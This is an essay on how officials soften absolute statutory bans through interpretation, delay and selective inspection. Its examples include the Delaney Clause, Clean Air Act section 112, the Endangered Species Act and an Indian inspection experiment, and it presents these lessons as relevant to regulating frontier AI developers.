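# How regulators use enforcement discretion when a statute forbids something absolutely

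## What an absolute prohibition is, and where officials still have a choice

Enforcement discretion is the power of an official to choose whether, when and how to act on a violation of the law. A police officer uses it when she waves a speeding driver on, and an environmental agency uses it when it responds to an illegal discharge with a phone call. This is usually uncontroversial because many regulatory statutes already require officials to be reasonable. Discretion is harder to justify when a statute forbids something outright. If a legislature has decided that no amount of a substance may enter a river, whatever prevention costs, an inspector who allows a small amount because the remedy is expensive is reconsidering a question the legislature already settled. Officials do this anyway, at every level from the inspector to the head of the agency. This matters to people who draft rules for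 frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), because a ban may be much less strict in practice than on paper.

### Absolute and qualified rules

An absolute prohibition is a statutory ban whose wording leaves no room to weigh cost, feasibility or benefit. A qualified duty is a legal duty that invites such weighing through a limiting word such as "reasonable" or "practicable". The US Clean Water Act, published on the federal government's GovInfo site in *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, contains both in a single section. Subsection (f) makes it "unlawful to discharge any radiological, chemical, or biological warfare agent", high-level radioactive waste or medical waste into navigable waters. Subsection (b)(2)(A) requires industrial plants to meet limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable". A plant owner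 can apply for a looser limit under (b)(2)(A) by showing that it is the most the owner can afford, but nobody can apply on that ground to discharge the warfare agents banned in subsection (f).

The word "any" does not by itself make a prohibition absolute. Subsection (a) of the same section makes the discharge of "any pollutant by any person" unlawful, but it makes an exception for discharges that comply with other parts of the Act, including the permit system.

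British safety law shows how the weighing works where a statute allows it. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which East Devon District Council's *Health and safety overview* explains as balancing the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of reducing it. The test favours safety. To justify doing less, an employer has to show a "gross disproportion" between a small risk and a large sacrifice, according to a Court of Appeal ruling in a coal-mining case quoted in SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*. English lawyers nonetheless call the employer's duty "absolute" and then say that practicability qualifies it. ETUI-REHS, a trade-union research institute, criticised this habit as confusing to continental lawyers. They call a duty conditional if it depends on an economic calculation, and that usage is more helpful here.

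### Fault is a separate matter

Strict liability is liability that does not depend on intent or negligence. People tend to confuse it with absoluteness because both sound severe, but a prohibition is absolute when a firm cannot defend a violation by citing the cost of compliance. A rule can have either feature without the other.

Civil liability under US environmental law is strict, which according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) means that it arises from the violation itself, whatever the violator knew. This applies both to a plant that discharges a warfare agent and to one that exceeds an "economically achievable" limit, even though officials considered cost when they set that limit. British workplace safety law also requires no proof of fault, but it considers cost as part of the defence. The prosecutor need prove only that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury,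 according to the summary of case law in Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the accused must then prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

The ban on discharging warfare agents is absolute, but a US criminal charge for violating it will usually depend on what the defendant knew or intended. EPA's *Fact Sheet* on civil enforcement says that breaking the law on purpose may lead to criminal action and jail. A crime with no mental element, such as the one in the Rivers and Harbors Act, is "a relative rarity" in federal law, according to *Environmental Criminal Enforcement*.

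| | Cost is no excuse | Cost counts |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of fault needed | Civil action for discharging a warfare agent | Civil action for exceeding an "economically achievable" limit |
| Proof of fault needed | Criminal charge of knowingly discharging a warfare agent | Negligence claim, in which the claimant must show that a reasonable person would have taken more care |

A May 2025 executive order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), "generally disfavored" strict liability offences and told agencies to reserve criminal prosecution for people who knowingly break regulations and cause significant harm. Such an order changes whom the government prosecutes, but it does not amend any statute to allow cost to be considered, so an absolute prohibition remains absolute for anyone the government does pursue.

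### Why legislatures write absolute rules

Part of the reason legislators write absolute prohibitions is moral. Rechtschaffen (2004), in *Promoting Pragmatic Risk Regulation*, cites the legal scholars Sidney Shapiro and Robert Glicksman, who observe that US risk statutes treat human life and the environment as having a value unrelated to economic measurement, even though other parts of the same body of law allow costs to be considered. To a legislator who sees a harm this way, a clause about affordability seems to put a price on life or the environment. The usual example is the Delaney Clause, the US ban on food additives that cause cancer.

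Legislatures may also prohibit something absolutely because they distrust the people who will apply the rule. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, adopted a "1-2-3 rule": staff had to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and an applicant who refused all three went to the bottom of the list. This was an agency's rule, not a statute, but a legislature can likewise take away officials' discretion because they have used it badly.

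Legislators may also want to send an unmistakable signal. New York's drug laws under Governor Nelson Rockefeller imposed severe mandatory sentences on dealers so that none could hope for a lenient judge. Violations of an absolute rule are also easier to prove. A water sample is enough under a flat ban, whereas a qualified duty requires someone to establish what was feasible, and the firm knows its own costs far better than an inspector does. Ease of proof seems the weakest of these motives, because a legislature can get much of the same benefit by putting the burden of proof on the firm, as the British Parliament did in section 40.

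Legislators may also write broad prohibitions because they expect officials to enforce them sensibly. The legal scholar W. Robert Thomas argues that a fuller set of criminal prohibitions is better than a sparse one, provided that the state also accepts an obligation not to enforce them to the maximum. On that view, applying a rule less strictly than its words require is part of the design. Richard Epstein, by contrast, warns that agencies overregulate because they know they can always grant a waiver, and that firms then depend on the favour of officials (reported in Nielson 2018, *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law*).

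### Why firm rules soften at the front line

A street-level official is an inspector, caseworker or other front-line official who applies a rule to particular cases. The standard account of their work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980), who had teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges in mind. He began from their working conditions. They have too few resources for their tasks, and demand for a service grows to meet any increase in supply. Their agencies' goals are vague or in conflict. Their performance is hard to measure, and their clients mostly have not chosen to be there, so their clients' opinions carry little weight.

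Nobody can do such a job as the rulebook describes it, so officials work out shortcuts for deciding which files to open first, which excuses to accept and what to overlook. Colleagues under the same pressure arrive at similar shortcuts. Lipsky argued that together, these officials' routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature wrote.

Adding rules does not remove this discretion and may increase it, because officials then have more rules to choose from. Lipsky pointed to welfare regulations so long and so often revised that staff could follow only the most basic of them, and to police officers who could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw in a day.

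His book describes both the Boston rule and the New York drug laws as failures of this kind. In Boston, staff were overwhelmed by applications and disliked sending people to live in projects against their wishes. They interpreted the exceptions broadly, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and misplaced other people's files. The integration plan failed. In New York, the district attorney, Richard Kuh, faced methadone patients who had occasionally sold a dose, for which the law prescribed life imprisonment. He charged them with lesser crimes, with penalties he thought fit what they had done, and newspapers praised him for it.

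It is unclear how far Lipsky's theory extends to pollution inspectors, since he warned that it applies less well where working conditions differ. Chemical companies have lawyers, unlike welfare applicants, and the goal of an absolute ban is not vague. But pollution agencies are also short of staff. Rechtschaffen cites a 1996 estimate that at least 700,000 US facilities came under federal environmental laws, while federal and state governments together made fewer than 100,000 inspections a year. Pollution inspectors also have freedom of action. When Susan Hunter and Richard Waterman surveyed people who enforced the Clean Water Act, over 40% reported "a great deal" of discretion or "total" discretion in carrying out inspections, and 60% reported having discretion over warning letters. These figures are old, and they measure how much discretion staff felt they had, not how they used it.

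### Six decisions and one factory

Suppose a statute reads, "No person shall discharge any amount of compound X into a river." A metal-plating plant with 200 employees uses X and filters its wastewater, but still releases a trace of it into a river. Officials can soften the ban when making any of six decisions.

1. What does the ban cover? A new instrument detects X at a level that the old one missed. The agency's lawyers can read "any amount" literally, or they can read it as any amount that the official test method picks up. On the second reading the works has broken no law and the story ends. Suppose that they choose the first.
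2. Where should inspectors look? The agency has ten of them for 900 sites. If they visit in rotation, the works sees one about every four years. If they go where neighbours complain, a plant on an empty stretch of river may never see one.
3. How should the agency respond? An inspector comes and finds X. She can do nothing, telephone the manager, send a warning letter, start the process for a binding order or refer the case for prosecution. She sends a letter that gives the works sixty days.
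4. When should it escalate? Sixty days later the works has a better filter and a smaller trace. The agency can issue an order or allow another sixty days. Believers in responsive regulation, a strategy that starts with persuasion and moves to punishment only if the firm does not cooperate, would probably allow the time.
5. How much should it punish? The trace persists and the agency decides on a fine. The statute permits up to $25,000 for each day of violation. Officials can count one day or all 120, and they can take something off for good faith or for a weak balance sheet.
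6. Should it announce that it will not enforce? Eleven other plating works turn out to have the same trace. The agency can deal with them one at a time, or its head can declare that for three years it will leave alone any plating works below a stated level. US courts leave most individual decisions of this sort to the agency, but a declaration for a whole class begins to look like an amendment of the statute.

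Small amounts of leniency at successive decisions multiply. Suppose the works has a one in four chance of being inspected in a given year, one in five of the violations inspectors find leads to a fine, and the average fine is a tenth of the maximum. Its expected fine for the year is then 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/10, or 1/200 of the maximum, though no official has done anything drastic. A researcher who studied only the size of fines would find leniency by a factor of ten and miss the factor of twenty that comes from the two earlier decisions.

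### Good softening, neglect and capture

Some leniency is clearly right. Nielson borrows an example from Judge Stephanos Bibas: a rule against knives in schools is aimed at an adult with a switchblade, and it makes no sense to enforce it against a child who brought a kitchen knife to cut a birthday cake. Thomas goes further and argues that even a state with money to spare should not enforce every law as hard as it can. The money would do more good elsewhere, the surveillance would be oppressive, and people who obeyed only out of fear would not be obeying for the reasons the state should want. As he says himself, his argument rules out little more than maximal enforcement, so it gives no particular reason to be lenient with the plating works.

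When the works gets a letter and no fine, an outside observer can't tell which of at least three explanations is right. The inspector may have judged the trace harmless and chosen to spend her week on a plant upstream that was killing fish, which serves the purpose of the statute. Officials may have neglected the file. Or the works may be a large company whose managers have influence with the regional director. That would be capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it regulates instead of the public's.

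Comparing many cases can show whether leniency reflects the statute's purpose, neglect or capture. If officials are serving the statute's purpose, they should be lenient where the harm is small, strict where it is large, and stricter when new evidence of harm arrives. If they are neglecting enforcement, harmful and harmless violations go unpunished alike, and hiring more inspectors reduces both. If the regulator has been captured, leniency would depend on a firm's size or connections when the harm is equal, and new inspectors would change little.

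Real data rarely fit just one explanation. Rechtschaffen reports an analysis of more than 300 federal penalty actions in which small firms were over twice as likely as large ones to face criminal sanctions, even after allowing for the harm they had caused. Capture would produce that pattern, but so would prosecutors finding it easier to prove who knew what in a small firm. Hunter and Waterman found that the EPA referred fewer Clean Water Act violations to the courts in states with higher unemployment, which fits none of the three explanations well. The officials may have been weighing jobs against clean water in good faith. That could be defensible for a qualified duty, and most Clean Water Act limits are qualified. But when a legislature prohibits something absolutely, it removes officials' authority to weigh the two.

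The purpose of a statute is also not always clear. Kuh could say that the legislature was targeting traffickers, not methadone patients. But the legislature had also meant to stop people like Kuh from making that judgment, and comparing cases will not show which aim should prevail. That depends on why the legislature made the rule absolute. If legislators distrusted the officials, even sensible leniency defeats their purpose. If they wanted to send a clear signal, quiet leniency in trivial cases does little to weaken it, but a public announcement would weaken it a great deal.

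Outsiders can also judge non-enforcement by its procedure, which requires no data on harm. Nielson considers non-enforcement most open to abuse when an agency acts without a request, on opaque standards and with no public comment. He finds it less worrying when the agency answers a formal request, applies neutral standards and has heard from the public first. But much everyday leniency follows no procedure. Nielson suggests that inspectors may make countless such decisions informally each day, and very few non-enforcement decisions of any kind are challenged in court. Researchers can compare the records of letters, orders and fines, but they have no record of a violation that an inspector saw and did not write down.

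## Deciding what the prohibition covers

An agency can soften an absolute prohibition before enforcement begins, either by interpreting the words so that an awkward case falls outside them or by delaying the finding that would bring the prohibition into force. A new interpretation is usually published, so it is better documented than an inspector's decision not to act, and people who object can challenge it in court. Delay is harder to detect and challenge. US agencies have used both methods under the ban on cancer-causing food additives, the Clean Air Act's rules on hazardous air pollutants, and the ban on federal projects that would drive a species to extinction.

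### The Delaney Clause

Congress passed the Delaney Clause for food additives in 1958 and a nearly identical one for colour additives in 1960. Under the first, no additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. Under the second, a colour that induces cancer "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed", so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not approve it. Neither clause mentions the dose, the size of the risk or the usefulness of the additive, and these omissions were deliberate. The FDA had allowed small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), Congressman James Delaney told his colleagues that this had opened a door, which "should be slammed shut and locked".

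Supporters of the Delaney Clause expected its ban to cover few substances, but chemists then learned to detect much smaller traces, and toxicologists identified many more carcinogens. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, notes that until the mid-1950s chemists usually reported any pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. A survey of 120 foods in the early 1980s found 60 chemicals, 39 of them below that level. Far more food was now known to contain something the law might forbid, even if it was no more contaminated than before.

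Even so, Merrill, who had been the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s, counted only four times that the agency used the clause to keep a substance out of food. Companies rarely asked it to approve a known carcinogen, and the statute offered several ways around the ban. Its definition of "food additive" excluded pesticides on raw crops and substances approved before 1958. Congress wrote those exceptions, but FDA officials decided which substances fitted them. (A bill to ban superintelligence would similarly depend on its definition.) The ban also required a finding that an additive "induces cancer", so officials had to decide which animal tests were appropriate, whether benign tumours counted, and whether one species was enough. Merrill guessed that they were more willing to find cancer in tests of a new additive than in tests of a familiar one.

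The FDA also distinguished a dye from its impurities. Green No. 5 contained traces of a chemical that caused cancer in animals, but the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. The FDA concluded that the clause applied only to the dye as a whole, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1984. This reading was lenient but consistent with the clause's wording, since nobody had found that the "additive" induced cancer.

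According to a Justice Department opinion on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, Congress itself loosened the food additive clause in 1962 to allow drugs such as DES, a carcinogen given to livestock, if they left no detectable residue in meat. The FDA approved the detection methods, so "no residue" meant none that an approved method could find. The food industry reported in 1979 that the detection limit for DES had fallen since 1958 from 100 parts per billion to one part per billion or better. Meat that passed the old test could therefore fail the new one. The lawyers in the plating-works example could likewise read "any amount" as any detectable amount, though they would have no amendment to support that reading.

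#### The de minimis exception

In 1986 the FDA went further and claimed a de minimis exception, which is an exception read into a rule for cases too trivial to matter. It did so for Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, two dyes used in cosmetics such as lipstick and face powder. The FDA accepted that both dyes caused cancer in laboratory animals. But a panel of government scientists had estimated the risk to people by extrapolating from the high doses in the animal tests to the small amounts that a cosmetics user would absorb. The FDA approved both dyes and said it would generally treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as de minimis.

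| | Highest estimated lifetime cancer risk |
|---|---|
| FDA's proposed threshold | 1 in 1 million |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million |
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion |

The United States then had about 240 million people. If all of them had used Red No. 19 throughout their lives, it would have caused about 27 cancers under the panel's worst-case estimate. For Orange No. 17, the chance of even one cancer in the whole country would have been roughly one in eighty.

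The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the estimates and called the risks trivial, but still ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". Under an earlier decision, agencies can usually ignore trifles unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", and the court found that Congress had been that rigid here. The neighbouring provision told officials to weigh probable exposure and cumulative effects for other hazards, but the statute required them to refuse any colour they found to induce cancer.

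The legislative history supported the same reading. Some scientists had asked Congress to let officials permit a minute amount of a carcinogen if experts thought it was probably harmless, and the House committee refused because this would weaken the clause. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, had testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose, and that if scientists learned how, his department would ask Congress for the power to use that knowledge. The FDA replied that a tiny calculated risk was different from a supposedly safe dose. The court thought this made the FDA's case worse, because a Congress that would not allow doses thought to be harmless could hardly have meant to allow doses with a small but real risk.

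As a fallback, the FDA argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art that did not cover a dye with a trivial human risk. The D.C. Circuit rejected this as the same exception moved to an earlier step. The FDA's own officials probably did not believe the argument. Merrill cites a congressional committee's finding that FDA staff and the commissioner were at first unwilling to use the de minimis theory, and reports that the Justice Department pressed the commissioner to withdraw his statement that the dyes induced cancer. The pressure to soften this rule seems to have come from above the agency, whereas Lipsky describes front-line staff bending their superiors' policies.

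The court itself set out a good argument for the FDA's reading. Colours that are poisonous but don't cause cancer faced a more flexible test. A manufacturer who could not use a carcinogen with a one in 20 million risk might switch to a poison with a one in 10 million risk, and the public would be less safe. But the FDA's reading made the Delaney Clause redundant. Additives already had to be "safe" under the general standard. As Merrill pointed out, if a carcinogen with a trivial risk counts as safe and also escapes the clause, the clause forbids nothing that the general standard would allow.

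#### Pesticides, and a dye that waited 35 years

The EPA made the same argument about pesticide residues in food and also lost. The law allowed some cancer-causing pesticides on raw crops, and it allowed their residue in processed food unless processing concentrated it above the level permitted in the raw crop. If that happened, as it might when grapes were dried into raisins, the Delaney Clause applied. In 1988 the EPA declined to ban four such pesticides because it considered their risk de minimis. It argued that strict enforcement would remove some fairly safe pesticides while leaving more dangerous ones that happened not to concentrate. The Ninth Circuit did not dispute that the EPA's system might be more enlightened, but held that only Congress could adopt it.

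The ruling threatened many more pesticides than the four in the case. When the Supreme Court declined to intervene, the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that EPA officials had counted at least 32 they might have to ban. The EPA moved slowly. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, it proposed to withdraw its approvals for the four pesticides in processed food but had not yet withdrawn the matching approvals for raw food, which its own policy required it to do. In the Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996, Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and put them under a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", as Cross (1997) explains in *The Consequences of Consensus*.

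So the courts' insistence on the literal rule did eventually make Congress reconsider it. But Congress left the rule alone for colour additives, and the history of Red No. 3 shows how long an agency can go without applying it. The 1960 law let dyes already on the market stay there provisionally for two and a half years while their makers tested them, and it allowed extensions. In 1985 the FDA was still proposing extensions for nine dyes, including Red No. 3 for some uses. In 1990 it refused to approve Red No. 3 for cosmetics because the dye had caused thyroid tumours in rats. But it had permanently approved the dye for food in 1969, and it left that approval in place for 35 years after refusing the cosmetic uses.

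Campaigners petitioned the FDA in 2022, and in January 2025 the agency withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 for food and swallowed medicines "as a matter of law" (FDA, 2025). It still thought the rat tumours were "of limited relevance to humans", according to Mondaq's *In Waning Days of the Current Administration, FDA Announces Red No. 3*. The Federal Register order set effective dates in January 2027 and January 2028 (also FDA, 2025).

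The FDA had good reason to think that Red No. 3, like the two cosmetic dyes, was a minor danger. A court struck down the exception for the cosmetic dyes little more than a year after the FDA announced and explained it. Red No. 3 stayed in food for more than three decades while the FDA left its old approval alone. Opponents can challenge a dye's approval at once because it is a formal act, but courts seldom review an agency's failure to act. An agency that wants to soften an absolute rule therefore has an incentive to do it silently, which deprives the public of the risk estimates and the argument.

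### Hazardous air pollutants

From 1970 to 1990, section 112 of the Clean Air Act did not contain the words "zero emissions". An early Senate bill would have prohibited emissions of hazardous pollutants unless the EPA could show that an exception was safe. According to Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, House and Senate negotiators replaced that prohibition with an instruction to set limits that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", without mentioning cost.

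This instruction is demanding but workable for a pollutant that is harmless below a certain concentration, because the EPA can find that concentration and set the limit somewhat below it. But the EPA generally assumed that carcinogens have no safe level, and its standard model estimated a cancer risk at every dose above zero. On that assumption, a limit with a margin of safety has to be zero. Read this way, the section would have closed much of the industry that made or used a carcinogen.

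The EPA could avoid setting a limit for a pollutant by keeping it off an official list, because the duty to set one began only with listing. After listing a pollutant, the agency had 180 days to propose a limit and another 180 to make it final, and existing plants then had 90 days to comply unless they obtained a waiver. The consequences of listing were so severe that the agency avoided it. By 1990 it had listed eight substances and set limits for seven, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). In the mid-1980s it was studying 37 "priority" pollutants, including benzene, which was already on the list. Graham cites estimates that the 37 together were associated with between several hundred and several thousand cancers a year.

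In the 1980s the EPA also began to publish notices that it intended to list a substance. Reed (1986) explains in *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* that these notices did not trigger the deadlines that a listing would have. The agency expected to take two years after each notice to decide whether to list, and nobody could enforce that timetable.

When the EPA did regulate, it considered cost when setting the standard. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, is a carcinogen with no known safe level. In 1976 the agency ordered plants to use the best available controls, which it expected to cut emissions to 5% of the uncontrolled level, and said it could make sure costs were not "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction. British judges use nearly the same test to interpret "reasonably practicable," but their statute calls for it.

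The Environmental Defense Fund sued, arguing that the EPA could consider only health. It settled when the EPA promised to propose stricter rules with zero emissions as the eventual goal. The EPA published the proposal in 1977 but took no final action on it, then withdrew it in 1985 because parts of it would have cost too much.

Another environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenged the withdrawal. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the agency in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1986). Judge Robert Bork wrote that science would never remove all doubt about small doses, so an official who considered only health would have to ban every emission. He added that Congress could have plainly required such a ban, but it had asked for the Administrator's judgment.

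The full court replaced that ruling in 1987 with a two-step decision. The EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, without considering cost or technology. It could then consider both in deciding how much further to go for the "ample margin". This was stricter than the panel's version but much looser than a standard of zero. The court held that "safe" did not mean free of risk. As Wichers and colleagues observe, the court did not define an acceptable risk either, so the EPA still had to make the choice it had been avoiding.

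The same court decided the vinyl chloride and cosmetic dye cases within a few months of each other, and the difference between the statutes explains the results. The air statute required an official to judge what was safe, which people can reasonably disagree about. The Delaney Clause required only a finding that a substance causes cancer in people or animals, and the ban followed automatically. A drafter who wants a prohibition to survive interpretation should tie it to a similar factual finding, though the agency can still be slow to make that finding.

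The EPA's decisions on radioactive emissions show how much discretion a regulator has in judging whether a risk is "significant". In one industry, it dismissed the risk because the people most exposed had only about a one in a million chance of fatal cancer, although so many people were exposed that it expected two deaths a year. In another, the people most exposed had a one in a thousand chance, but the EPA dismissed the risk because few people lived nearby and it expected only one death every 13 years. Reed thought these judgments "rather arbitrary". The agency also considered the high cost of controls in both cases. Without that, it is hard to understand why it relied on individual risk in one case and expected deaths in the other.

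### Whether stricter words lead to weaker rules

John Dwyer, a law professor, used section 112 as his main example in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). He argued that legislators who vote for perfect safety get credit for putting health above money, and leave an agency to decide which factories to close. The agency can't apply the statute literally without causing an economic and political disaster, so it delays, or invents a milder rule and defends it in court. It also can't openly discuss how much safety is worth paying for, because the statute is supposed to have settled that.

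John Mendeloff had argued similarly in *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988) that over-strict standards for workplace chemicals lead to too little regulation. Firms have more reason to fight a very costly standard, so the agency spends years collecting evidence to defend it in court. It finishes a few strict standards and leaves most hazards with old limits or none. Suppose that each of 189 pollutants kills ten people a year. An agency that eliminates seven of them saves 70 lives a year, while one that halves all 189 saves 945. Mendeloff was writing about a statute that limited safety standards to what was feasible, so his argument is about strictness in general. It should apply more strongly to a statute without that limit.

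The record of section 112 fits both arguments. An EPA official told Congress that doubts about whether the agency could consider cost had made it reluctant to regulate some pollutants, and the notices of intent are hard to explain except as a way to avoid the deadlines. But strictness was only one cause of the delay. The EPA often lacked data on exposure and harm. It also thought it could save more lives by controlling common pollutants such as smoke and ozone, and in the early 1980s the Reagan administration had little interest in the programme.

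Congress rewrote the section in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to require the greatest reduction achievable, taking cost into account. The EPA was to return to the remaining health risk in a second stage. Wichers and colleagues feared that the new programme would work no better than the old one, but they were too pessimistic. The EPA went on to set standards for dozens of industries. The rewrite does not show how much of this improvement came from considering cost, because Congress had also taken away the EPA's control of the list. The increase in regulation under a less demanding standard seems to support Mendeloff, but the agency might have regulated more even under the old standard if it had been unable to avoid listing pollutants.

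Giovinazzo's *Defending Overstatement* is the best reply to Dwyer. He agrees that nobody can carry out parts of the Clean Air Act as written, but thinks Congress knew this and overstated its demands on purpose, because it expected industry to resist and officials to look for excuses. He argues that categorical language removes those excuses when an agency is deciding whether it must act, and that officials can be practical later about how. His example of what happens without such language is the EPA's 2003 decision that carbon dioxide fell outside the Act, which cited uncertainty and cost among other reasons. An appeals court upheld the EPA in 2005, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2007.

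Absolute goals can also force companies to invent things. The 1970 Act set car emission limits that no existing device could meet. Manufacturers missed the original deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. A qualified duty to use the best available technology would have given manufacturers less reason to develop such a device, and some reason to hide it if they did.

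Defenders of such goals also say they mobilise the public, and the air cases offer some support. A demand for zero is easy to understand and gives campaigners something to bargain with. The Environmental Defense Fund described the 1977 vinyl chloride proposal as a compromise between the existing rule and what it might have won in court. Environmental groups also forced the EPA to finish rules for radioactive emissions by suing over missed deadlines. But the most successful lawsuits were about deadlines, which judges can easily enforce. Campaigners did win a promise on how strict a limit should be, but the EPA abandoned it eight years later.

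I think Dwyer and Mendeloff are right about section 112 and Giovinazzo is right about cars, and that the two cases differ in who could delay.

 

Congress itself set the emission limits for cars and the deadlines for meeting them. Under section 112, however, the EPA controlled the first step, and an agency that fears the consequences of a rule can decline to start the process.

### Where the costs go

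Under other parts of the Clean Air Act, regulators can lawfully consider cost at a later stage. Section 109 tells the EPA to set national limits for common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the agency tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles. It accepted that ozone certainly had no safe level and that particles probably had none, but it set both limits well above zero. Trucking companies and other industries argued that the EPA must have been considering something besides health, and asked the courts to let it balance costs against benefits openly.

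In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards. The Court said little about how an agency could ignore cost and still set a limit above zero for a pollutant that is harmful at any level.

To meet a national limit, states have to write plans that decide which factories and vehicles must cut their emissions, and by how much. They may consider cost when they do. Farber (2002), in *Rethinking Regulatory Reform after American Trucking*, argues that this stage produces "a rough balance" between costs and benefits. He describes the EPA as an aggressive negotiator that needs the cooperation of states and firms. He worries that so much policy emerges from these negotiations, because outsiders can't easily see who decided what.

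Much of this is not softening, because the Act itself lets states choose cheaper ways of reaching the limit. It becomes softening when a state misses the limit and officials accept the failure because compliance would cost too much. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Cost dominates states' planning meetings, although someone who read only the *Whitman* opinion would think it had no place in American air policy.

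### Endangered species

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies to make sure that nothing they carried out, funded or authorised would "jeopardize the continued existence" of an endangered species. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court applied this to the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. The nearly finished dam would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The Court stopped the project, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant "to halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost".

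Congress softened the rule almost at once. In 1978 it created a committee of senior officials that could exempt projects. The committee refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, so Congress exempted it by name in a 1979 spending bill. That year Congress also changed agencies' general duty, requiring them to ensure only that a project was "not likely" to jeopardize a species.

Under section 7, an agency whose project might affect a protected species consults the Fish and Wildlife Service, or a sister agency for most marine species. Most consultations are informal and end when both sides agree that harm is unlikely. In the others, the Service writes a formal opinion. If it finds that the project is likely to jeopardize the species, it must suggest an alternative that would not, where one exists.

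Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li counted the results in *Data Contradict Common Perceptions About a Controversial Provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (2015). The Service recorded 88,290 consultations from January 2008 to April 2015, of which 6,829 were formal. Only two ended in a finding of jeopardy or of unlawful damage to critical habitat. No project was stopped or extensively altered because of such a finding.

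These figures show that section 7 does not regularly block development, but they don't show whether officials have softened it. Builders who know that the rule is absolute have a strong reason to move a road or change the construction season before they ask for a formal opinion, and the informal stage exists partly to let them do so. If every builder made the necessary changes at that stage, there would be no findings of jeopardy even if officials applied the rule strictly.

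The definition of jeopardy suggests another explanation. The Service's regulations define it as an action that would "reduce appreciably" a species' chances of survival and recovery. A threshold like this is reasonable because the loss of one animal rarely threatens a species, but it allows many small losses. If twenty projects each destroy 2% of the remaining habitat, about a third of it disappears, though no single project's effect may look appreciable. The regulations require the Service to take past damage into account, which should prevent this, but an official must still decide at some point that the next project goes too far.

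The decline in jeopardy opinions gives some reason to suspect that the Service has softened its application of the prohibition. A World Wildlife Fund count for the years around 1990 found hundreds of them, under much the same statute. Agencies may have learned to design better projects since then, or the Service may have become less willing to find jeopardy. Researchers could test this by comparing the first plans that agencies submitted with the projects they built, and then checking how the species fared. Substantial changes to the plans, along with stable species, would show that the prohibition was working without formal jeopardy opinions. If the plans barely changed and the species kept declining, the Service had interpreted jeopardy so narrowly that harmful projects no longer counted as violations.

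## Deciding where to look for violations

Even a broadly interpreted ban has little effect on a firm that doesn't expect to be inspected. Choosing which firms to inspect also leaves less of a record than reinterpreting the statute. An inspector who spends a week at one plating plant writes a report on that plant but nothing about the other 89 sites on her list. If she never visits some of them, no document records a decision to skip them.

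An agency chooses which sites to visit, when to visit them, and whose measurements to believe. Most agencies measure little themselves. They depend on data from sources that have a reason to report good results: the firms they regulate, auditors those firms hire, or local governments that would suffer from bad results.

### Random and targeted inspections in Gujarat

The best evidence on whom to inspect comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India whose Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. The board enforces numerical limits on discharges rather than outright bans, but it has the same problem of finding violators. It can order a violating plant to close and have its water and electricity cut off.

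A team of economists ran an experiment with the board on a sample of 960 plants. In 2008, before the experiment began, inspectors visited these plants about 1.2 times each on average, and visited roughly 40% of them less often than the rules prescribed. They took pollution readings at just over 40% of the plants, and about 85% of those had at least one reading above the limit.

Figures like these suggest that the board needed more inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they would help by doubling the inspection rate at half of 960 plants, chosen by lot. The experiment required the board to assign the extra inspections at random rather than let officials choose where they went. The other 480 plants stayed under the old system, in which officials picked their targets. The officials who decided how to respond to violations did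 not know which group an inspection report came from.

At the end of the experiment, the researchers had pollution measured at the plants in both groups and kept the results from the regulator. Duflo and colleagues (2018), in their *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, compare the readings with the legal limit and with several multiples of it:

| Reading below | Share of readings in the comparison group | Change with extra inspections |
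|---|---|---|
| The limit | 61.4% | +3.7 percentage points |
| Twice the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 points |
| Five times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 points |
| Ten times the limit | 97.5% | No change |

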